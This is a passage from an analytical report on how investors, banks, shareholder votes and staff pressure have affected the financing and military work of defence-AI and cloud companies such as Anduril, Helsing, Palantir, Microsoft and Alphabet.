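| Shield AI | March 2026 | $2 billion | $12.7 billion | Advent, JPMorganChase, Blackstone |
| Anduril | May 2026 | $5 billion | $61 billion | Thrive Capital, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Helsing | July 2026 | $1.8 billion | $18 billion | Dragoneer, Lightspeed, Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase, CPP Investments and others |

The German drone maker Quantum Systems raised $1.2 billion in the same month as Helsing's funding round, and its valuation more than doubled to about $8 billion, according to a report carried by Euronext.

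Anduril said it would spend the $5 billion from its Series H round on manufacturing capacity and research (Washington Technology, *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round*, 2026). By July it was discussing another round at a valuation of about $100 billion (Jeans and Wang, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*, 2026). In October it let current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $90 billion. Buyers in such a sale pay the employees, so an investor who refused to buy would not have deprived Anduril of any money, though a lower share price might have made it harder for the company to attract staff with shares.

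Large banks have joined the venture firms. In October 2025 JPMorgan announced plans to invest $10 billion directly in companies in security and other industries it considers critical to the United States, according to Washington Technology's *Shield AI closes $1.5B Series G round and moves on acquisition* (2026). Only some of that will go to military AI, but the sum is slightly larger than Crunchbase's 2025 total for all defence technology.

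Many of these investors used to avoid defence. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, wrote in a letter quoted by Resilience Media that defence did not attract significant venture money when he and his co-founders started the company in 2017. The number of firms investing in defence technology rose 41 per cent in 2025. An analyst at the data company CB Insights, cited by C4ISRNET (2026), said that mainstream venture firms had dropped their ethical objections and now presented such investments as support for democratic values.

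### Whether European firms went short of money

The best evidence that investors' refusals once mattered comes from Europe. Pawel Chudzinski, a partner at the Berlin venture firm Point Nine Capital, told Fortune (2023) that a defence start-up had been "a no-go" until about two years earlier. According to an EU paper cited by Euronews (2025), American venture capital and private equity firms made 80 deals in aerospace, defence and security worth more than €2.2 billion between January 2022 and July 2023, while the EU had nine worth €32.7 million.

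That gap is too large for ethics alone to explain. The Pentagon buys far more than any European defence ministry, and American start-ups in most industries find it easier to raise money. The EU total is also so small that one deal could change it greatly. Helsing raised €209 million in September 2023, two months after the period ended, which is more than six times as much as the nine deals combined.

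A study for the European Commission, published in January 2024, surveyed smaller defence companies. CSIL, a research firm that worked on it, reports that 40 per cent found it hard to get finance. In 2021 and 2022, 44 per cent did not seek a bank loan and 68 per cent did not seek equity (money in return for shares). The study estimated that small and medium-sized defence companies were short of about €2 billion in equity and €1 billion to €2 billion in loans.

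Those figures are easy to over-interpret, because a company that didn't ask for money wasn't refused it. Some owners may have expected a refusal, but others may have had enough cash or not wanted outside shareholders, as is common in family firms. Agence Europe compares the figure for loans with an average of 6.6 per cent among all small EU companies, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Surveys of small companies often count those that didn't apply only if they expected a refusal. Most of the defence companies were also ordinary suppliers rather than AI start-ups.

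Commentators also disagree about the cause. CEPA, a think tank, writes that, according to the study, strict interpretations of environmental, social and governance criteria are to blame. CSIL's own summary first lists the industry's dependence on government orders, its heavy regulation and the caution that military technology requires, then adds ethical concerns and rigid readings of those criteria as a further difficulty.

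Surveys that ask defence companies whether finance is hard to get can mix ordinary loan refusals with exclusions. Suppose a bank turns down two drone companies. The first has a prototype but no customers, and the bank would refuse any company in that position. The second has a five-year contract with a defence ministry, but the bank's policy forbids lending to companies that earn most of their revenue from armed forces. Both would report that finance was hard to get, although only the second was refused because of an exclusion policy.

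Some banks do refuse defence companies on policy grounds. CEPA reports that many European banks lend only to defence companies with mainly civilian revenue, and that some exclude the industry altogether. The NATO Innovation Fund's *New Research Finds Barriers to Capital Remain for Innovators* (2025) lists restrictions on financing weapons and dual-use companies as one of four barriers, along with banks' unfamiliarity with the industry, inconsistent regulation and the belief that these companies are risky. The fund invests in defence start-ups and wants banks to shorten their exclusion lists, so it had no reason to play down the restrictions.

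RUSI, a British defence think tank, found in *Are ESG Standards the Scapegoat for Stalling Defence Growth?* that sustainability rules and many investors' own ethical policies had little effect on the industry's access to capital, though some fund managers did exclude defence. Bruegel's *Sustainability rules are not a block on EU defence financing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the rules but argues that investors stay away because they fear for their reputation. A banker who refuses a drone company a loan for fear of protesters may have no personal objection to drones, but the company has still lost the loan because of what it makes, so this counts as an effect of stigma rather than financial risk.

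The evidence therefore suggests that exclusion made funding scarcer for small European defence firms, but does not show by how much. It is stronger for bank loans than for venture capital.

### How the European rules changed

The European Investment Fund (EIF), which invests public money, used to prohibit the venture funds it backed from investing in makers of weapons and ammunition under its standard terms. Because the EIF is one of the largest investors in European venture capital, this clause also restricted a great deal of private money.

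Its parent, the European Investment Bank (EIB), also refused to finance weapons. It could support dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, but only for projects that were expected to earn more than half their revenue from civilian customers. That condition, which the EIB dropped in May 2024, would have ruled out a company like Helsing. In March 2025 the EIB opened its lending to purely military equipment and facilities, but kept its ban on weapons and ammunition. A maker of surveillance drones could then qualify without any civilian sales, but a maker of attack drones still could not.

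The Commission and the EIF also launched a Defence Equity Facility in January 2024. It has €175 million to invest in private funds between 2024 and 2027 and aims to attract a total of €500 million, according to PE Insights. It focuses on dual-use technology such as cyber and space systems.

Funding rose after these changes. Dealroom and NATO Innovation Fund's *Defence, Security and Resilience in Europe* (2026) counts $8.7 billion of venture capital in 2025, up 55 per cent in a year. Its definition is very broad, and the largest deals include investments in quantum computing and a drug-discovery company. The two categories closest to military work are surveillance and decision-making, and battlefield mobility. Together they received about $2.6 billion, and each grew by around 60 per cent.

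The new rules can't explain much of that growth. It came mainly from rounds of more than $100 million, and the EIF's share of a typical venture fund is far too small to decide whether rounds that large happen. North American investors, whom the EIB's policies don't bind, provided a growing share of the money. European governments were also promising to spend much more on defence, which would have attracted investors under the old rules too.

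Small companies would have gained the most from looser ethical clauses, but their results are mixed. Early-stage funding in the broad category used by Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund fell by 10 per cent in 2025, although it rose for companies working on defence in the narrower sense. Lending to start-ups in the broad category reached $1.4 billion, 26 times as much as five years earlier. The European Parliament's 2026 study *Advancing the inclusion of SMEs* still finds considerable financial, regulatory and political barriers for small firms. Relaxing the ethical clauses should have helped these firms more if the clauses had been the main obstacle.

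### When a refusal stops a funding round

Whether a refusal affects a company depends on how much more money investors have offered than the company wants. If the price stays the same and other investors don't change their minds, a simple formula gives the limit:

*Largest share of offers that can drop out = 1 − (money sought ÷ money offered)*

Helsing's July 2026 funding round gives a rough idea of how much money investors could withhold without leaving a company short. Early reports in May put the round at $1.2 billion, but it closed at $1.8 billion with the valuation unchanged at $18 billion (Dina, 2026, *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*). Investors who supplied a third of the money could therefore have refused, and Helsing would still have raised the original sum on the same terms. The share that could have refused was actually higher, because Helsing says that demand significantly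 exceeded even the larger amount.

If more investors refuse than the formula allows, the company can lower its share price. Shield AI sold $1.5 billion of ordinary new shares at a valuation of $12.7 billion including the new money, so the buyers got 11.8 per cent of the company. If refusals had forced it to accept a 10 per cent lower valuation, excluding the new money, the buyers would have got about 13 per cent. The existing owners would have given up about one percentage point more of the company, but Shield AI would have had the same $1.5 billion to spend on its software and aircraft.

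A company can also change the kind of finance it uses. Shield AI raised a further $500 million by selling preferred shares with a fixed return to Blackstone's funds. Such shares are closer to a loan than to ordinary ownership, and they attract investors who care more about steady income than about the company's growth.

A funding round fails when too few investors are willing to invest at a price the founders can accept. This risk is much greater for a new company because it may know only a few funds that invest in its field and country. Suppose each fund independently has a 30 per cent chance of liking the company, and the company needs only one to invest. The table shows the company's chance of success if none of the funds has a weapons clause and if four-fifths of them do.

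| Funds the company can approach | No fund has a weapons clause | 80% of funds have one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 30% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 76% |

The same proportion of refusals does far more damage to the company with only five funds to approach. The percentages are invented, but they show how exclusion could have left small European firms short of funding while having little effect on American ones. They also don't account for herding. If a respected fund declines for ethical reasons, others may wrongly assume that it found a flaw in the business, and a few refusals could then stop a funding round that should close according to the formula.

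Governments now provide some of the replacement money. Besides the American loans and share purchases described earlier, 24 NATO allies have put more than €1 billion into the NATO Innovation Fund. In June 2026 the fund announced another investment in Stark, a German maker of attack drones, alongside the American venture firms Sequoia and Founders Fund (NATO Innovation Fund, 2026). The EIB's ban on funding weapons would keep it out of such a deal. Several European countries have also set up their own defence funds.

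Rich individuals can also provide money that cautious institutions withhold. Daniel Ek, the co-founder of Spotify, invested €100 million in Helsing in 2021 through his investment company, Prima Materia, when many European funds still avoided defence. He is now co-chairman of Helsing's board. People investing their own fortunes don't answer to pension savers and aren't bound by fund agreements that forbid weapons. A single investor like this can be enough to sustain a company through the years when refusals would hurt it most.

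Companies can easily replace investors who refuse to fund them partly because of the current boom. Garfinkle (2026) examined whether defence technology is in a bubble and expected friction ahead either way. If investors offer three times what a company needs, it can lose two-thirds of that money and still complete the round, but if they offer only 1.1 times as much, losing more than about 9 per cent leaves it short. Ethical refusals would therefore matter most in a slump, when they would also be hardest to distinguish from ordinary caution.

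### Stock market listings

Listing on a stock exchange would expose these companies to many more investors with exclusion lists. A company that lists usually sells new shares, so a pension fund that declines to buy them withholds money from the company itself. Later, index funds that copy the whole market will buy the shares automatically unless their rules exclude the company. A listed company also has to publish its accounts, which makes it much easier for investors to apply a rule based on the percentage of revenue that comes from armed forces.

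Crunchbase expects nearly four dozen defence companies to be candidates for listing, according to CryptoRank's summary. Investors have been eager so far. Shares in Swarmer, which makes software for controlling groups of drones, rose more than 500 per cent above their offer price after it listed in 2026. At that level of demand, Swarmer could have lost most of its potential investors and still sold the whole issue. However, one small company's first days of trading are a poor guide to demand for a much larger share sale.

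An Anduril listing would matter most, but Schimpf has said the company is in no hurry to go public. It can raise billions privately, and share sales like the one in October give employees cash without a listing. In Europe, no venture-backed company in the broad category used by Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund went public in 2025. Founders can also keep voting control after a listing, so new shareholders may gain little say over the company's contracts.

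### Borrowing for data centres

The large cloud companies have become more dependent on outside money, mostly from lenders. Amazon and Alphabet long paid for their data centres largely out of profits, but AI has made the buildings and chips so expensive that both now sell bonds to help pay for them. In November 2025 Alphabet sold $17.5 billion of bonds in the United States, and Amazon sold $15 billion in its first dollar bond sale for three years. Because bonds fall due, investors regularly have the chance to refuse to lend again.

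Investors would have to refuse to buy Amazon's bonds in very large numbers to leave the company short of buyers. Orders peaked at about $80 billion, so roughly four-fifths of the demand could have disappeared before that happened. Investors often order more bonds than they expect to receive, so the real margin was smaller, though still wide.

Lenders also have little financial reason to care about the military contracts. The Pentagon's main cloud computing agreement, signed in December 2022, allows it to spend up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle by 2028. If it spent the full amount, the four companies would share about $1.6 billion a year, a little over a tenth of 1 per cent of their combined 2024 revenue of around $1.3 trillion. They have other military and intelligence customers, but even ten times as much work would be only about 1 per cent of revenue. Keeping or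 losing all of this work would not affect their ability to repay a bond.

The position is different for a company like Shield AI, whose business is nearly all military. Blackstone has to judge how long armed forces will keep buying Shield AI's products, because its fixed return depends on those sales. Steady government orders therefore make Blackstone's finance cheaper for Shield AI.

Bond investors could try to influence a cloud company's military work through the terms of the loan. Some companies already sell bonds whose interest rate rises if they miss an environmental target, and the rate on a similar bond could rise if the borrower failed to publish its rules on military use. An increase of 0.1 percentage points on $15 billion would cost $15 million a year, enough to outweigh the profit on a small contract. But investors offered Amazon about five times as much as it borrowed, so it had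 no need to accept such a condition.

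## What happened when investors pressed Palantir, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon

Shareholders have pressed the big suppliers of military AI much harder than lenders have, running long campaigns at Palantir, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. Two of these companies gave up some military work after criticism. Alphabet's Google decided to leave a Pentagon project in 2018, and Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025. Staff or journalists seem to have mattered more than shareholders in both cases.

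### Palantir

Storebrand first asked Palantir for information in April 2024, before it sold its shares in the company, and received no reply to any of its requests. In October it disclosed that it had sold the shares, worth about $24 million, according to CTech's *Palantir’s Israel contracts prompt $24M Storebrand divestment over rights concerns*. Storebrand objected to products, including AI-based predictive policing systems, that it said supported Israeli surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza.

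Palantir was worth nearly $100 billion at the time, so Storebrand sold about 0.025 per cent of the company. For comparison, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, moved to sell about $100 million of his own shares in November 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Alex Karp Wants to Sell $100 Million of Palantir Stock*). Karp had said in early 2024 that Palantir had lost employees over his public support for Israel and would probably lose more. Since he accepted that loss, he is unlikely to change course over one small shareholder.

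Larger sales followed in 2026. In March, the Belgian banks KBC and Degroof Petercam reportedly removed Palantir from their sustainable funds, and a third Belgian bank, Argenta, removed it from all its funds. ABP sold Palantir shares in April. The Dutch asset manager Cardano cut its Palantir holding by 89 per cent in the first quarter, selling about 5.9 million shares worth roughly $1 billion at the price at the end of 2025. Cardano told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that it was reclassifying some companies under its sustainability rules.

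Other European investors were buying Palantir shares. Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative outlet, and its partners found that more than 100 European banks, asset managers, insurers and pension funds had raised their combined stake in the company by over 60 per cent in a year (Grasso, 2026, *100+ European asset managers and banks criticised for investing in Palantir*). The largest of them, Norges Bank, increased its investment by 60 per cent during 2025, to almost 29 million shares worth $5.1 billion.

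If that 60 per cent refers to the number of shares, Norges Bank bought about 11 million, nearly twice as many as Cardano sold. (If it refers to their value, Norges Bank must have sold some, because Palantir's share price more than doubled in 2025. But the article talks of money pouring into Palantir, so it probably means shares.)

Many of these buyers may not have deliberately chosen Palantir. The company joined the S&P 500 in September 2024, and funds that track the index then had to buy its shares. Santander told the reporters that outside managers had chosen its holding, and BBVA said its shares came from client transactions and investment funds. Nearly all of the largest holders said they supported international guidelines that call for checks on companies accused of human rights abuses.

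Palantir's share price rose from a little over $40 when Storebrand disclosed its sale to about $176 at the end of 2025, then fell 19 per cent to $143 by the annual meeting on 3 June 2026. Most of the divestments coincided with the fall in early 2026, but they were too small to explain it. Cardano sold about 0.25 per cent of Palantir's shares, which would lower the price by about 0.3 per cent even on van der Beck's high estimate of how strongly prices respond to selling.

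The campaign also had no visible effect on sales to governments. Palantir's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $1.63 billion, 85 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) AGM 2026 summary*, and its government revenue was still growing by about 80 per cent a year in the third quarter. Some clients in New York reportedly decided in March not to renew their contracts, but that loss of business came from customers worried about their own reputations rather than from investors.

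### The vote at Palantir

Investors who kept their shares asked Palantir to examine the harm its products might do. In February 2026, New York City's comptroller, who oversees five public pension systems with about $311 billion, asked the board to commission an independent review of the company's work for the US Department of Homeland Security. The comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* covered immigration enforcement, not the armed forces. In May, 34 investors with more than $336 billion in assets wrote to the board about Palantir's checks on how customers use its products.

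A Catholic order, the Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, put a broader request to a vote, asking Palantir to publish a human rights impact assessment, a study of the actual and possible effects of its products on people's rights. The board replied that the assessment would produce no "materially useful information" and cited its duty to keep customers' information confidential.

The proposal got 13 per cent of the vote in June. Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), a group that works with the sisters, calculated that 56 per cent of outside votes supported it, after excluding the shares of founders, directors and executives and assuming that they had all opposed it. The proposal's supporters included Norges Bank, the Californian pension fund CalPERS and the British asset manager L&G. Storebrand could not vote because it had already sold its shares.

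Palantir still refuses to carry out the assessment, and the sisters filed the proposal again in October. An industry report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre attributed a 5.76 per cent fall in the share price around the meeting partly to the proposals' lack of support. This explanation seems unlikely, because investors already knew that the founders could defeat any proposal and so learned little from the result about the company's future profits.

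In November 2026 Palantir began to put more emphasis on protecting civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links this to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington, which suggests that the new emphasis was aimed mainly at politicians and officials. Investors may have made the subject harder to avoid, since they had raised civilian deaths in Gaza and Iran and the sisters had refiled their proposal only a month earlier. But if Palantir had wanted to satisfy these investors, it could have agreed to the assessment they had asked for. Instead it offered a sales argument that also appeals to its biggest customer, and there is no direct evidence that investors prompted it.

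### Microsoft

Microsoft is the strongest case for outside pressure because it found that a military customer might be breaking its rules and cut off the services involved. The order of events helps separate the possible causes.

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of October 2023. According to the agency's account in SecurityWeek, the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to compile information from mass surveillance, which it checked against its own AI systems for choosing air strike targets. Microsoft reviewed its work and said in May that it had found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

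Fifty-nine shareholders with more than $80 million in Microsoft shares filed a proposal on 1 July about how the company checks for human rights abuses by customers, according to *Risky Business*, a briefing that supported the proposal. Together they held roughly 0.002 per cent of the company. There was no public sign that Microsoft changed anything in response that month.

The Guardian then reported on 6 August that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Nine days later Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said Microsoft's standard terms banned this type of use (Microsoft, 2025). Current and former employees and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters later that month. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff that Microsoft had disabled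 some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

The Guardian's report was probably the decisive cause. Without it, Microsoft would probably have stood by its May finding. The report described a particular unit and a use that Microsoft's terms prohibited, so the company could check the claim against its own records without reading the customer's files. Covington found supporting evidence, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the newspaper and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

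Staff protest probably made the story harder to ignore. Smith announced the decision in an email to employees that didn't mention shareholders. He wrote, "I know many of you care about this topic", and had discussed the matter at a recent staff meeting. But protest alone seems unlikely to have been enough. Employees had raised similar concerns since 2024 without getting the services withdrawn, and Microsoft fired four workers who took part in the 2025 protests.

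The shareholders' role in this decision is harder to establish. Their proposal came before The Guardian's report, but it called for a study of Microsoft's checks, not an end to any service. They voted on it ten weeks after the withdrawal. Shareholders may still have added to the general pressure. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, lists them with employees and the public among those who had raised concerns.

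Shareholders may have had more influence on what Microsoft did afterwards. The company said it was improving its reviews of national security contracts before signing them, and would look again at its policies when circumstances changed. It also gave employees a new way to report worries about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. These changes deal with much the same subject as the shareholders' proposal. But Covington had suggested some of them, and before any shareholder voted, Smith had promised to apply lessons from the review. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains that the steps have no deadlines and few details.

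Microsoft gave up little in the withdrawal and kept the rest of its Israeli military business, which included at least 635 active subscriptions, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). A year after the protest, its organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut its remaining ties, KIRO 7 reported in *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

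The surveillance may not have stopped either. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not comment. If the move went ahead, the campaign changed Microsoft's conduct but only inconvenienced the unit.

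### Staff pressure at Google since 2018

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is an even clearer case of staff changing a company's decision. Maven was then a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

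The employees had an advantage that most shareholders lack. Google was competing for a small number of AI researchers and couldn't easily replace the skills of those who left, whereas a shareholder who sells takes nothing from the company. The contract was also small, at about $9 million according to one executive, although internal emails suggested that the work could grow to be worth far more.

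The effect didn't last. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other suppliers, and Palantir now provides the main system. Google fired about 50 employees in 2024 after protests against its cloud contract with Israel, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. By 2026 it had agreed to run its AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other investors, now lists Project Maven, US immigration enforcement and work for Israel among Alphabet's high-risk uses.

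Amazon's employees had less success. In 2018 some of them asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police and to stop hosting Palantir on its cloud. Amazon didn't suspend police use of the software until June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, and it kept hosting Palantir.

Staff pressure therefore seems to work best when employees are hard to replace and the contract is small. It also depends on managers fearing resignations more than losing military business. Google's managers evidently feared resignations more in 2018 than they do now.

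### Proposals at Alphabet and Amazon

Alphabet's shareholders voted on similar issues in 2025 and 2026. A 2025 proposal for human rights checks in conflict zones received 562 million votes, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board*. That was about 4.5 per cent of the votes cast. The closest proposal in 2026 concerned data privacy and received 6 per cent. According to the text PRI published, it was a request to explain how gaps in Alphabet's controls could lead its products to facilitate "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting".

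These figures understate outside support because the founders and other insiders hold special shares with ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a seller of company filings data, assumed that all these shares were voted against the privacy proposal and excluded them. On that basis, 18.5 per cent of the remaining votes supported it. The same method gives about 14 per cent for the 2025 proposal. The two proposals were different, so the increase doesn't show that opinion had shifted.

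Microsoft has only one class of shares, so its official results are a better guide to opinion among its owners.

| Company and year | Subject of the proposal | Official support | Estimate without insiders' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Human rights checks on customers | 26.3% | not needed |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Data centres in countries with poor human rights records | 27.5% | not needed |
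| Palantir, 2026 | Human rights impact assessment | 13% | 56% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Human rights checks in conflict zones | about 4.5% | about 14% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Data privacy, including surveillance and targeting | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Amazon, 2026 | AI services for Israel and the US Department of Homeland Security | no vote | no vote |

Amazon's shareholders did not get to vote in 2026. The American Baptist Home Mission Societies had proposed similar resolutions at earlier meetings, and Amazon said support in 2024 had been too low for another vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS*. Under US rules, a company can leave out a proposal that won too little support at recent meetings. The required support is 5 per cent if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15 per cent if twice and 25 per cent if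 three times or more.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also became less of a check on companies that year. It used to give an opinion when a company wanted to leave a proposal off the ballot, but it stopped doing so for most requests in November 2025. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

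Even a successful vote might come too late to affect Amazon's contract with Israel. The text of the blocked proposal, also published by PRI, cites an investigation which found that the contract forbids Amazon from suspending or restricting its services, even if Israel breaks Amazon's terms of use. If that is right, Amazon can't restrict services as Microsoft did without breaking the contract. Investors who want a supplier to be able to withdraw would need to influence it before it signs.

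Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also fell, from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Part of the decline may reflect a change in the proposals. One at Amazon, for an AI advisory council centred on workers, received almost no votes.

### The case for voting instead of selling

The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue in *Exit versus Voice* (2022) that people can achieve far more by voting as shareholders on what a harmful company does ("voice") than by selling its shares or boycotting its products ("exit"). They find that voting leads the company to the best choice for society if most investors care even slightly about other people, whereas exit does so only if everyone cares a great deal.

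A shareholder with a small stake loses very little money by voting for a change that could do a lot of good. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a surveillance contract that earns $10 million a year and does $50 million of harm to other people. Ending it would leave society $40 million better off, and an investor with $1,000 in the company would lose one cent a year. Even if that investor values a dollar for a stranger at a millionth of a dollar for themselves, the net benefit to others is worth $40 to them. They would vote to end the contract if they thought their vote might decide the result.

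Selling the shares would give the same investor much less influence, because a sale could affect the company only by slightly changing its cost of capital.

The argument depends on investors holding small stakes in many companies, so that no investor loses much when one company gives up a profitable contract. It also requires that most of the votes belong to people who care at least a little about the harm, that those people can put the question to a vote, and that managers obey the result. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales find that if most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voice, though neither generally produces the best outcome.

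Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that a socially minded investor can have a large effect through voting by buying the last few shares needed for a majority. If 49 per cent of votes already favour a change, an investor with a little over 1 per cent can decide the result. Engine No. 1, a small investment firm also mentioned in the interview, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021 with support from the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street.

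Microsoft is a fair test of the argument because its shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares. The shareholders behind the human rights proposal held about $80 million in shares, and they persuaded the owners of more than $600 billion in shares to vote with them. Selling their own shares could not have had nearly that reach, but the proposal still lost by almost three to one.

One reason is that shareholders disagree about whether a cloud contract with Israel's military does more harm than good, whereas the model assumes that everyone knows how much damage the company does. JLens, an investment adviser linked to the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against Microsoft's proposal and welcomed its defeat. ADL (2025) described the proposal as part of a boycott movement aimed at Israel. Even a shareholder who cares about other people would vote against the proposal if they accepted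 that view.

Another reason is that most people own shares through funds, and the fund manager usually votes on their behalf. The index managers BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Geode together own over 22 per cent of Palantir. According to a report cited by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, BlackRock and Vanguard opposed all or nearly all shareholder proposals in 2025. Savers who care about surveillance may therefore own a large part of these companies with no influence over the votes.

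The proposals are also much weaker than the votes in the model. Investors use them to request reports and assessments, and most shareholder proposals in the United States don't bind the board even when they pass. If a majority at Microsoft had backed the proposal, managers could have studied the company's checks on customers, as requested, and still kept every contract.

Microsoft's shareholders were due to vote on the proposal again on 8 December 2026. The investors behind it now hold more than $300 million in shares, almost four times as much as a year earlier. In the new text, published by the Catholic justice organisation IPJC (2026), they argue that Microsoft's checks don't work because a newspaper found the misuse and the company didn't.

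### Where founders control the votes

Outside investors have much less voting power at Palantir because three founders, Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel, hold a class of shares that gives them 49.999999 per cent of the votes. Palantir told investors before it listed that this lets the founders effectively control the outcome of votes even if they own far less than half the shares.

Outside shareholders could not have passed the proposal in 2026. If 56 per cent of outside votes came to only 13 per cent of all votes cast, outsiders cast about 23 per cent of the total. Insiders' share was well above 50 per cent because they own other shares too, and many small investors don't vote. Even if every outside vote had supported the proposal, it would have lost by more than three to one. Buying another 1 per cent of Palantir, as van Binsbergen suggests, would not have come close to changing the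 result.

Founder control could also keep the proposal off the ballot. If shareholders vote on the assessment again in 2027, it will need 15 per cent support to be sure of another vote soon afterwards. That would take about 65 per cent of outside votes if turnout were the same. At a third vote it would need 25 per cent, which outsiders couldn't reach even if they all voted for it. Palantir could then exclude the proposal for lack of support, even if most of its independent shareholders had voted for it every time.

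The usual argument against divestment, that investors who sell give up their votes, is weaker at Palantir because those votes can't change the outcome. Sellers do lose the chance to embarrass the board with a result like the 56 per cent, but for a fund that mainly wants to avoid complicity, that is a much smaller loss than giving up a vote at Microsoft.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also control enough votes (52.7 per cent) to defeat any shareholder proposal. In 2026 a proposal to give every share one vote failed with 31 per cent of the official total, but it received an estimated 96 per cent when shares that carry extra votes were excluded.

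Low official support also limits what investors can ask for. The 2025 proposal on conflict zones fell just short of the lowest threshold for a repeat vote, which may be one reason investors asked about data privacy in 2026.

A board may still respond to a proposal that it expects to defeat. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and later cited it when opposing a proposal for more board oversight of AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this proposal as the only one that influenced the company. However, the timing doesn't show that the proposal caused the change, and creating a committee is a much smaller step than giving up a military customer.

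Anthropic has gone further than either company in limiting shareholders' control. Under the structure it set out when it filed to go public in October 2026, a trust elects most of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A single share, held through a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg* (2026). Public shareholders will have almost no control until the founders lose theirs, which happens if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days.

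But founder control can protect a company's limits on military use as well as its military contracts. Anthropic kept its two limits during the dispute with the Pentagon despite some investors' frustration. Ordinary shareholders might have voted to accept the Pentagon's terms to protect billions of dollars in revenue, but under the new structure they could not force the company to do so. An investor who likes Anthropic's limits has reason to welcome the founders' control, but cannot enforce the limits if the founders change their minds.

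Broccardo, Hart and Zingales argue for voice on the assumption that ordinary shareholders' votes decide what a company does. At Palantir, Alphabet and Anthropic, campaigners have to persuade a few people who can't be outvoted. Customers and employees can still put pressure on those people, which helps explain why they have had more success than shareholders.

### Selling after talks fail

Investors can also talk to a company first and sell if it refuses to change. KLP, the Norwegian pension fund, did this with the American truck maker Oshkosh and the German industrial group ThyssenKrupp. In 2024, UN experts named both among the suppliers of arms or equipment to Israel. KLP questioned the companies and excluded both in June 2025, after deciding that neither could show it had properly checked how the Israeli military might use its products.

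Oshkosh makes military vehicles and ThyssenKrupp supplied warships, so neither case concerns AI. But KLP's method would suit a software company, because KLP asked for evidence of checks on a customer and did not need to classify the product as a weapon. KLP also told the companies what they would have to do to remain acceptable.

The threat was still very small, because KLP held only about $3 million in the two companies together. Neither is known to have stopped supplying Israel because of the exclusion. ThyssenKrupp listed its warship business as a separate company in October 2025, but it had planned this long before KLP sold its shares, and it kept a majority stake.

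Investors also can't start talks with a company that doesn't answer them, as Storebrand found. Palantir had little reason to answer an investor with a $24 million stake. A threat to exclude Palantir would have been more serious coming from Norges Bank, which held $5.1 billion of its shares at the end of 2025. Norges Bank voted for the human rights assessment in June 2026, but it could not threaten exclusion when Palantir refused, because Norway had suspended ethical exclusions.
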